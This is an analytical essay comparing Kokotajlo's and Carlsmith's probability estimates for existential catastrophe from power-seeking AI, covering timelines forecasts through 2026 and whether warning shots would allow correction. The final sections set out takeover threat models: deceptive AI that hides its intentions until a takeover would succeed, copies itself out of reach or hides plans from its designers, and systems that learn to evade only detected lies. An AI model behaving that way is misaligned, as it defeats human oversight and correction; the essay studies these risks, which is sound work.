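# Daniel Kokotajlo's review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

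## The 2021 report and the probabilities Kokotajlo gave

In 2021, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded work on AI risk, solicited outside reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, including one from Daniel Kokotajlo. Carlsmith had estimated about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and Kokotajlo estimated about 65%. An existential catastrophe here means an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by a permanent loss of control over the future. Both men assigned probabilities to the same six-step argument, so it is fairly easy to see where they disagree.

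### The draft, the form and the dates

Carlsmith was at the time a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, according to the introduction to Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021). He announced his draft on 28 April 2021 in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He wrote there that the report was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but that it gave his own rough and unstable views, not the institution's.

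According to his biography, Kokotajlo gave up a PhD in philosophy to work at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case outcomes. The Center hired him as full-time research staff in 2020, according to its own account of that year, quoted in *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding*. He later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project.

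Open Philanthropy gave reviewers a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that asked whether they found the reasoning in each section of the report persuasive and requested rough probabilities for the claims it supported. A separate question near the end asked for an overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six claims hold. In the instructions, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the claims were imprecise and asked only for a loose sense of the reviewer's views, since it considered even a rough number better than a word like "plausible". A footnote suggested comparing bets as one way to estimate a probability. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than win $10,000 if the event happens.

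Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), another reviewer, dated his copy of the form 10 August. Carlsmith (2021) published the answers on 16 December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with some replies of his own and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. He added more reviews to the page in 2022 and 2023. In a note dated May 2022, he raised his own total probability to above 10% but left the six separate probabilities unchanged. The version of the report on the preprint server arXiv, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), followed in June 2022. The numbers below are from 2021.

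### The six premises

The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. In plain words, and with the short names from the reviewers' form:

1. Timelines: it will become possible, and affordable, to build "APS systems".
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
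4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

"APS" stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system can consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", and he warned that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

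Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does this, but a thermostat does not. A planner is strategically aware if its model is good enough for it to work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo is not strategically aware, because its model covers only a Go board. The argument requires strategic awareness because a system that cannot represent the benefits of power has no reason to plan for it.

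Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a slightly odd sense. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can build efficiently are flammable, he would say there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. So the second premise can be true even if nobody particularly wants a strategically aware planner. Carlsmith gave the premise an 80% probability. He doubted it mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without forming an APS system.

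The third premise, the easiest to misread, compares two difficulties and concerns only power-seeking misalignment, a system's tendency to seek power in ways its designers did not intend because of problems with its objectives. An APS system with other faults would still pass if it never sought power in this way in the situations it actually met after deployment. Carlsmith expected full alignment, over all possible inputs, to be very difficult, but he was much less sure about alignment in the situations a system would actually meet. He thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, ordinary testing should catch many problems, and a system would need a fairly particular set of motives to feign good behaviour successfully. He gave the premise a probability of 40%.

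The trillion-dollar threshold in the fourth premise is in 2021 dollars and covers all the failures together. For comparison, Carlsmith noted that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion and Chernobyl about $770 billion, and that one estimate put the cost of Covid-19 in the United States at $16 trillion. The threshold is therefore roughly six times the cost of Katrina, and damage on that scale would fall far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of 65%. His reasons for hope were that smaller failures might prompt a response in time, that some misaligned systems would be limited, and that everyone has strong reasons to avoid a mistake that size. Against these he weighed the number of incautious actors in the world and his pessimism about international coordination.

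Carlsmith gave a 40% probability that a costly failure would become a permanent one. He thought things would look dire by the time of such a failure, but he did not regard the outcome as settled, especially if capabilities grew gradually. He gave the last premise 95% and said he had not thought about it very much.

### Multiplying the numbers

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment, for example, is nowhere near a 95% forecast that AI will disempower humanity. It is his answer to a narrower question: given that APS systems exist, that the incentives are strong, that alignment is the harder path and that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, how likely is it that humans lose control for good? With the numbers set up this way, the probability that all six premises hold is

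P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5),

where the bar means "given". This is exact. It does not require the premises to be independent of one another, only that whoever supplies the numbers has really taken the earlier premises on board before answering each later one.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all the premises. Kokotajlo's multiply to 0.77 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 43.5%, which is 8.5 times Carlsmith's 5.1%. The table shows both sets of answers, the ratio between them at each step, and the probability that remains after each step.

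| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Ratio | Remaining, Carlsmith | Remaining, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 77% | 1.2 | 65.0% | 77.0% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 1.9 | 20.8% | 52.0% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 1.4 | 13.5% | 46.8% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 5.4% | 44.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 1.03 | 5.1% | 43.5% |

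Kokotajlo's stated overall estimate, 65%, is even higher than the product of his six probabilities. He acknowledged this in a comment under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he plotted the distribution those six numbers imply and described his real one as somewhat more pessimistic.

Kokotajlo's product is 8.5 times Carlsmith's, but Carlsmith was not very confident in his own numbers. In the discussion under the April announcement, he reported that putting low and high guesses into the premises moved his total between about 0.1% and about 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Kokotajlo's product is just above that 40%, roughly what Carlsmith would have got by taking the pessimistic end on every premise.

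### Where the gap comes from

Each man's total is the product of his six probabilities, so the ratios between their answers multiply to give the gap between their totals. Disempowerment contributes most to the gap (2.4 times), followed by alignment difficulty (1.9) and high-impact failures (1.4). Timelines and incentives add little, and the two men nearly agree about catastrophe.

Carlsmith's and Kokotajlo's different probabilities for disempowerment affect their results more than their different probabilities for timelines. If Carlsmith had used Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment and kept his other numbers, the product of his probabilities would have risen from 5.1% to 12.2%. Using only Kokotajlo's 77% for timelines would have raised it to 6.1%. Similarly, using Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment would lower Kokotajlo's product from 43.5% to 18.3%, while using Carlsmith's probability for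 timelines would lower it only to 36.8%.

The last two columns of the table are perhaps more informative than the ratios. After three premises, Kokotajlo is at 52.0% and Carlsmith at 20.8%, and Kokotajlo's figure hardly falls after that. Given that APS systems are feasible, that there are strong incentives to build them, and that misaligned ones are much easier to build than aligned ones, his numbers imply an 84% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, while Carlsmith's imply 25%. A large part of the dispute is therefore about whether, if the technical problem is hard, humans would notice misaligned systems and contain or fix them before those systems took lasting control. Carlsmith thought there was a decent chance of that. According to the published table, Kokotajlo was pessimistic about how adequately civilisation would respond and doubted that suitable warnings would come.

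The exact split between the fourth and fifth premises may be unreliable. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, wrote in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he found the two hard to judge separately. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a leaked pathogen or a policy that slows growth, and these differ greatly in how close they bring people to losing control. He would have preferred to skip the fourth premise and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage". If Kokotajlo and Carlsmith pictured different disasters when they read it, some of the factor of 1.4 may belong with the factor of 2.4, or the reverse. It is safer to use the combined effect of the two premises, which both come from the form's section on correction. Together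 they account for a factor of 3.3, compared with 2.6 for the other four premises combined.

Timelines play a small part, even though the published table gives 2030 as Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of such systems, because the first premise covers any arrival by 2070. A system that arrives in 2030 counts the same as one that arrives in 2069, so forecasters with very different medians can give similar probabilities. Kokotajlo also left a fair amount of room for being wrong. His median of 2030 and his 77% by 2070 leave only 27% for the four decades between and 23% for later or never. Even certainty that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 would have raised the product of Carlsmith's probabilities to no more than 7.9%. The first row of the table would have looked very different if Carlsmith had chosen 2035 as his deadline. He explained that he chose 2070 so that he and his readers would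 keep in mind that they, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims tested.

This arithmetic captures only the direct effect of early arrival. Timelines can also affect the later premises, because the conditional probabilities depend on what the world is like when the systems arrive. Carlsmith, explaining his 40% for alignment difficulty, noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at. Someone who expects nine years has less reason to count on such progress, and less reason to think that institutions will first have gained experience with milder failures. The six numbers alone do not show how much of Kokotajlo's 75% on alignment difficulty, or of his 95% on disempowerment, depends on his timelines.

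## When advanced AI would arrive

The timelines argument in Kokotajlo's review drew on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a thought experiment he published in March 2021, about two months before Carlsmith announced his draft. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs of compute is a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo asked what AI developers could have done in 2020 with that much more compute, and enough memory and bandwidth to use it, but no new ideas. They could have used about 10^35 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations) on a project, compared with about 3 × 10^23 for training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year.

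### What developers could do with 10^35 FLOP

Kokotajlo sketched five projects. For OmegaStar, developers would apply the methods behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, to a neural network about the size of a human brain. They would train it on tens of thousands of video games from the online shop Steam and other material. For Amp(GPT-7), they would train a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 on text, sound and video, then have many copies work on parts of a larger problem. The other three projects were re-running evolution, simulating a scanned brain, and doing engineering by massive search and simulation.

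He put the chance at 90% that this much compute would be enough for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He did not expect anyone to have that much compute soon. This estimate mattered to him because of a forecasting model that Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, drafted in 2020. Cotra estimated how much training compute transformative AI would need if developers had only the ideas of 2020, giving a probability distribution over orders of magnitude. She then projected how quickly developers would get more compute and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. Together, these estimates give the probability that transformative AI arrives by any given year.

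Cotra put 50% of her probability at or below +12 OOMs. Raising that to 80% while otherwise keeping the shape of her curve would make every smaller requirement 1.6 times as likely. Kokotajlo calculated that this change alone would move the median arrival date to the late 2030s.

### From +12 OOMs to +6

To get a median of 2030, Kokotajlo needed a claim about much smaller amounts of compute. He thought developers could gain about 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) by then and reach roughly 10^29 FLOP, with the help of better algorithms and a willingness to spend perhaps $50 billion on a single training run. According to Carlsmith's reply, Kokotajlo then argued that anyone who puts 80% or more on +12 OOMs being enough should put at least 40% on +6. Spreading 80% evenly over 12 OOMs puts 40% on the first six.

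Kokotajlo defended the step by drawing the probability curve of someone who accepts the 80% but does not want to believe in short timelines. Such a person might put 1% on needing one more OOM, 2% on needing two, 3% on needing three, and so on, which adds up to 21% by +6 and 78% by +12. But the twelfth OOM alone then gets 12%, and only about a fifth of the probability remains for everything beyond it, so the curve has to drop steeply just after its peak. Kokotajlo thought this was absurdly overconfident, because nobody in 2021 knew enough about AI to think +11 so much more likely than +13.

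This is a good argument against a sharp peak near +12, but it does not justify 40% by +6. Even the curve that Kokotajlo found silly has about 20% by +6, and in the same discussion he suggested 25% as a minimum for someone at 80% by +12. Reaching 40% also requires judging that the first six OOMs deserve about as much probability as the next six. Kokotajlo believed this but acknowledged that he had not argued for it in the post.

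Some readers thought the step failed for a simpler reason. The projects in the post all use about 10^35 FLOP, so these readers didn't see why they should change anyone's mind about 10^29. Showing how to build something for a trillion dollars doesn't show whether a million would be enough. Kokotajlo replied that someone might think a planned bridge could take anywhere from a hundred tons of steel to a billion, and then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000. They would rule out the highest figures and spread that probability over all the lower ones, including the lowest.

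Another reader pointed out that this works only if the news is equally likely under each remaining possibility, and gave an example with two fair coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The probabilities of these scores start at 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a 3, but the probability of a 1 should stay at 50%. Spreading the lost 25% over the other two scores in proportion would wrongly raise it to 67%. Similarly, someone who gives +4 OOMs a chance only because of some possible surprise may learn almost nothing about +4 from OmegaStar.

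Kokotajlo conceded that readers had some idea of how the news affected the smaller amounts. He replied that the case for +12 would be nearly as strong for +11 or +10, so it lowers the probability of the middle of the range as well as the top and leaves relatively more for the bottom. That seems right for people who think a small amount of compute could be enough because the same methods might work at a smaller scale, but it applies much less to people who were expecting a surprise.

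The disagreement about dates was partly about what an AI would need to be able to do to take over. One objection to OmegaStar was that a game of StarCraft takes thousands of steps, while winning a war might take billions, each with far more to perceive, so a system able to take over might need several orders of magnitude more compute than Kokotajlo allowed. He expected skill at many shorter games to carry over to much longer tasks. He also thought a dangerous system could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and chief executives do, without having to fight a war or control robots.

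### Carlsmith's 20% for 2030

Carlsmith suspected that much of the argument's force came from a trillion being such a large number. Kokotajlo said the number meant nothing to him, which was why he had wanted concrete examples. But he admitted that he had not explained why OmegaStar would be transformative. His reasons were roughly that performance improved predictably with scale and that larger models had begun to do new things, such as learning a task from a few examples.

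Carlsmith then worked through the exercise for APS systems. He warned that he was making up the probabilities as he went along:

- He gave 35% to scaling up and fine-tuning models that learn from quick feedback, as GPT-3 does when it predicts the next word.
- If that failed, he gave 40% to OmegaStar-style training on longer tasks. This adds 40% of the remaining 65%, or 26 points.
- If both failed, he gave 10% to anything else, which adds 10% of the remaining 39%, or about 4 points.

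Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for advanced AI, and a 25% chance that 10^29 FLOP or less would be. He subtracted 5 points from the 25% because, even if 10^29 FLOP were enough in principle, developers would still have to gather data, run preliminary experiments, build expertise and find funding. That left about a 20% chance of advanced AI by 2030, plus a little for new techniques, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%.

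Carlsmith noticed that these answers were in some tension with his report. In the report, he had estimated a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, which left half a century for new ideas. He was now giving the same probability that the ideas of 2020 alone would suffice if developers had enough compute. He said the exercise might raise his overall estimate, but he also worried that it was distorting his judgement, because he had no strong model of how compute turns into results.

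Part of the disagreement came from a misreading. Carlsmith thought Kokotajlo was saying that people should put at least half of whatever probability they gave +12 on +6, and he objected that this would force everyone into an even spread. Kokotajlo meant only people who gave +12 80% or more, which leaves little probability for anything above +12. Once Carlsmith understood this, he accepted something close to the claim, and Kokotajlo agreed that someone with a lower total could reasonably put relatively little on +6. They still disagreed about whether the probability for +12 should be 65% or Kokotajlo's 80–90%, which Kokotajlo called the crux.

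### Would the method have worked in earlier decades?

Carlsmith proposed testing the method by imagining oneself in an earlier period, without knowing what happened next, and asking what probability one would have assigned by the same reasoning to each millionfold increase in compute. If people in every decade would have found the next millionfold increase just as impressive, the method is of little use.

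Kokotajlo thought the method would have done fine in the past. Before about 2010 there were no scaling trends to extrapolate, and he guessed that leading experts in 2010 would have doubted that Amp(GPT-7), as described to them, could even produce grammatical English. Spending on AI training was not rising quickly either, so a forecaster would have expected to gain only one or two orders of magnitude in a decade, compared with the five or six expected in the 2020s. Artificial networks were also expected to approach the size of a human brain in the 2020s. He conceded that the method might have started to give short timelines around 2015.

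The point about spending is the stronger half of this reply. A forecaster in 2010 who thought +12 OOMs would be enough with 80% probability, and who spread that probability evenly, would have assigned about 6.7% to each OOM. One or two OOMs would then have given a 7–13% chance of transformative AI in the 2010s, which is not an unreasonable forecast. The claim about what experts would have said in 2010 is plausible, but it is a guess because nobody asked them.

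Carlsmith also doubted that better scores would mean a model was an APS system. He cited DeepMind's 2021 paper on Gopher, a large language model, which reported that scale helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense than with other subjects. Both men expected the trends to continue for at least a few more orders of magnitude, but they disagreed about what the resulting models would be able to do in practice.

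### Does the difference between 20% and 50% matter?

Kokotajlo thought the difference between their probabilities hardly mattered for decisions. Carlsmith thought it could matter, especially to someone who believes that early arrival makes the risk much higher, for instance because it leaves less time for correction. Kokotajlo is right about whether to prepare for the possibility that advanced AI arrives by 2030, since either probability is high enough to justify that. Carlsmith is right about other decisions, such as whether to start a ten-year research programme, because the chance that AI would arrive before the programme finished is a fifth on his numbers and a half on Kokotajlo's.

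Kokotajlo later used Carlsmith's answers, 25% by +6 and 65% by +12, to guess that someone with those views would reach 50% at about +10. He entered that requirement in an online model of AI progress in which AI speeds up its own development, and got a 50% chance of a "singularity" by 2033. This should not count as Carlsmith's forecast, since the +10 was Kokotajlo's guess and the rest came from the model's other settings. But it suggests that someone could hold Carlsmith's views about compute and still expect advanced AI in the early 2030s.

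### How a 2030 median fits with 77% by 2070

Kokotajlo's median of 2030 seems odd given that he put the probability of advanced AI by 2070 at only 77%. His comments suggest an explanation, though he may have reasoned differently. If he put 90% on 12 more orders of magnitude of compute being enough with existing ideas, and half of that on the first six, he would have had 45% by 2030, and a few points for new ideas would bring it to 50%. Growth in compute would then slow sharply, because developers can raise their spending from millions of dollars to billions only once. At the older pace of one or two orders of magnitude a decade, the next forty years would add only 4 to 8 more.

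Failure to build advanced AI by 2030 would also be evidence that the problem was harder than it looked. On this reading, most of Kokotajlo's probability falls in the years when compute grows fastest, and the rest tapers off over a long period. The remaining 23% is more than the 10% he gave to 12 additional orders of magnitude of compute not being enough. The difference could reflect the chance that developers never reach that much compute, or that something stops them.

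### Kokotajlo's later forecasts

Since 2021 Kokotajlo has forecast several milestones, none quite the same as an APS system. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

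Kokotajlo then came to think the scenario was a little too fast and at one point gave 2029 as his median. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By then his group was also forecasting an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median for it more than a year earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, and moved it earlier again in August.

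*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained one of its methods with a simple calculation. Suppose AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, the extra speed (the multiplier minus one) doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall forecast was earlier, partly because the group's full model allows for AI speeding up its own improvement.

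The starting value is very uncertain. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of four times, while a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR warned was probably too low. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting value of 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, and 1.04 pushes it back to spring 2030. Even the lowest measurement therefore changes the date by only about two years if the five-month doubling holds, so most of the possible error in the forecast comes from the doubling time.

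The largest recent change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

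| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | APS systems | Median 2030 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in *AI 2027* | 2027 most likely, median somewhat later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
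| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The forecasts from August 2026 onwards assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, which the group had not made clear before. On that assumption, Kokotajlo now expects something stronger than an APS system about three years before the date he forecast in 2021 for APS systems. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed him on 27 November together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027, and put the chance of superintelligence before 2029 above 50%. Erdil put that chance at 10–20%, because he doubted that AI could keep improving itself for long on a fixed supply of chips and data. His median for full automation was 2040. Both men were discussing AI well beyond what Carlsmith's definition of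 an APS system requires.

### The evidence at the end of 2026

Training compute has grown about as fast as Kokotajlo assumed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. That is about 1,700 times GPT-3's total, an increase of 3.2 orders of magnitude in five years. Grok 4's total is still 200 times short of 10^29 FLOP. Developers would pass that level by 2030 if compute kept growing at the same rate, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the growth to slow.

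FLOP totals have also become a poorer guide to what a system can do. Developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, says that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

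The first part of the APS definition, advanced capability, means beating the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. AI systems have improved at mathematics far faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. Todd projected that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, on tasks with checkable answers. Kokotajlo and his co-authors judged in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against current AI agents.

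Matching experts on selected tasks falls short of outperforming the best humans at research as a whole, and according to Kokotajlo's own forecasts, AI companies still need their human engineers and researchers. Current systems have probably met this part of the definition for some narrow tasks. They are close to meeting it for some of the broader kinds of work that Carlsmith listed, but further away for others.

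Agentic planning is the easiest part to grant, because coding agents routinely work out a series of steps and carry them out. In the comments on Carlsmith's reviews, Ben Garfinkel proposed a stricter idea of planning, in which a planner must be able to improve a decision by thinking longer, without further training. He doubted that a plain feedforward network, which maps its input to an output in a single pass, could do this. Models that reason before they answer can do it, and Todd considers this extra thinking one of the main drivers of recent progress.

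The evidence for strategic awareness is less direct. An AI that helps to design training experiments must understand fairly well what more computing power would do for a model, which is one of the requirements in Carlsmith's definition. But it may not understand its own position as well as a human in its place would, or use that understanding when it plans.

So far Kokotajlo's forecast for 2030 looks closer than Carlsmith's, though the result is not in yet and will not completely vindicate either of them. If APS systems arrive by 2030, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome 2.5 times the probability that Carlsmith did. If they do not, Carlsmith will have given the actual outcome 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo's original argument has held up less clearly than his forecast. He reasoned from what developers could do with the methods of 2020 and enormous compute, but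 much of the progress since then has come from newer methods and far less compute than 10^29 FLOP. The Gopher paper may even have been right that scale alone would not produce a breakthrough in mathematics, since developers did not rely on scale alone.

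## Whether warning shots and correction would prevent disaster

Carlsmith's and Kokotajlo's estimates differ most on how people would respond to misaligned AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith used "correction" for cases in which people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and stop it. A lab could easily shut down an AI that it noticed trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to get rid of. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming failure, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act in time.

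The fourth and fifth premises roughly describe two opportunities for correction, one before misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage and one after. Assuming the first three premises, Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that the damage would never get that high. In the remaining 65% of cases, he gave humans a 60% chance of keeping control anyway, which adds 39 points, for a total 74% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Kokotajlo's estimates imply a total of 14.5%, with 10 points from correction before the trillion-dollar mark and 4.5 from correction after it. More than half of the difference between the two totals comes from the chance of recovering after that much damage.

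### Why Carlsmith expected people to catch some failures

Weaker systems are easier to stop. They are also worse at judging when someone will catch them, so they should misbehave more often where people can see it. Carlsmith thought researchers would even try to provoke such behaviour in contained settings. He said people should be alarmed if AI agents lie to humans, break out of contained environments, get unauthorised access to resources or manipulate their reward channels.

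He expected larger failures to change the conditions in which companies build AI. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws, sign international agreements or ban some kinds of systems. He pointed out that people have held back from powerful technologies before. Accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States, perhaps to a harmful degree. Nuclear weapons spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

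To gain the power it seeks, a system may need money, computing power and a way to hide from governments, companies and banks. Some routes to power, such as developing new technology, may require laboratories and factories that are hard to conceal. The system would also face the defences of its time, which Carlsmith expected to be much better than those of 2021 and to include other AI systems.

Even so, he thought it overoptimistic to rely on warning shots. People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it only to avoid lies that they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer even if nobody has fixed the problem. And some developers might carry on despite the warnings. Carlsmith compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated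 the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and the problem was still getting worse in 2021.

These considerations informed his 65% and 40% estimates. He expected a good number of warnings before any trillion-dollar failure, so such a failure would happen only if people had responded to them inadequately. Earlier efforts at correction would already have failed by then, leaving people in a poor position to try again.

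### Mutineers who keep quiet

Carlsmith's table of the reviews records three objections from Kokotajlo on this subject:

- Much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots or correlates with them, and there are many ways not to get suitable ones.
- Civilisation's response would probably be inadequate.
- Disempowerment is very likely once high-impact failures have happened.

The table does not give the reasoning behind these objections, but Kokotajlo had already written about warning shots. Under the definition in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a warning shot must change the outlook of a substantial fraction of the relevant actors, such as governments and AI researchers, so even a severe failure does not count if it leaves everyone's views unchanged.

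In a separate online discussion, Kokotajlo argued that an attempt by AI systems to take over the world might come without warning. He was defending a claim by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that deceptive systems might all turn on people at once, when it was too late to recover. Kokotajlo distinguished between being able to take over the world, being good at deception, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. All three abilities could improve gradually. But if AI systems became good at deception and at judging their chances before they became able to take over, they would not attempt a takeover they expected to fail, so their first attempt would probably succeed.

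He compared this to a ship's captain who suspects his crew might mutiny. The crew have good reason to keep quiet until morale is low enough, and the captain unpopular enough, for them to win. The captain may get no warning even though nothing about the crew changes suddenly. Carlsmith made a similar point in a footnote. Understanding why power is useful may take much the same knowledge as understanding how to avoid getting caught, so an AI could misbehave openly for only a very short time, or never.

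Another participant objected that people deceive each other all the time over much smaller things, and everyone knows it. An AI might, for example, trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, which would be a warning shot. Kokotajlo replied that the company would try to get the money back or shut the AI down, which gives an AI with larger plans a reason to wait. He allowed that an AI with a short-term goal might not care what happened to it afterwards, and that another might use the money to put a copy of itself somewhere out of reach. He would expect smaller deceptions by default if AI developed slowly, in many places and in many forms, but he thought other kinds of development more likely.

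The other participant then gave rough probabilities for warnings of different severity, assuming that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems can deliberately do that much damage.

| Severity of the warning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
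| A lot of damage and huge news | An AI blows up a building and hides its plans from its designers | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | An AI tries to release a pandemic that would kill everyone, but fails | 20% |

Kokotajlo also expected some of the weaker warnings. He thought they would make institutions only moderately more cautious, while a failed takeover would make them much more cautious. The other participant thought that lesser incidents could also make institutions much more cautious. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how people would react to a bad but limited incident, not whether one would happen.

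Developers might also catch deception in training, before they release a system, since an AI has to develop its skill at deception somewhere. Hubinger would not have counted this as a warning shot, because his definition required a deployed model that causes obvious harm in the real world. The other participant was willing to count it.

An AI's first deceptions would presumably be clumsy, unlike those of human mutineers, who already know how to keep a secret when they board the ship. Carlsmith compared these early deceptions to children's lies, which adults easily spot. Catching these deceptions helps only if developers then change the system's goals. Soares predicted that developers who found an AI planning to kill everyone would retrain it until the plans no longer showed up in their tests. Carlsmith expected a much bigger reaction to such blatant plans, but he was less sure about subtler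 signs.

### Failures that are large but survivable

Soares expected warning shots that did a trillion dollars of damage to be rare, because he thought few AI systems would be capable of that much damage without also being capable of killing everyone. He expected small improvements in the quality of an AI's thinking to make large differences to what it could do. A million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds might be useful for a task where the same amount of work by six-year-olds would be useless, and he thought AI developers could move from the lower level of ability to the higher one in a weekend.

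This is consistent with the 95% he gave to high-impact failures, because a successful takeover would itself do more than a trillion dollars of damage and so satisfy the fourth premise, even if no smaller disaster came first. Anyone who expects most high-impact failures to be takeovers should give the fifth premise a very high probability, as both Soares and Kokotajlo did. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his own probability for it.

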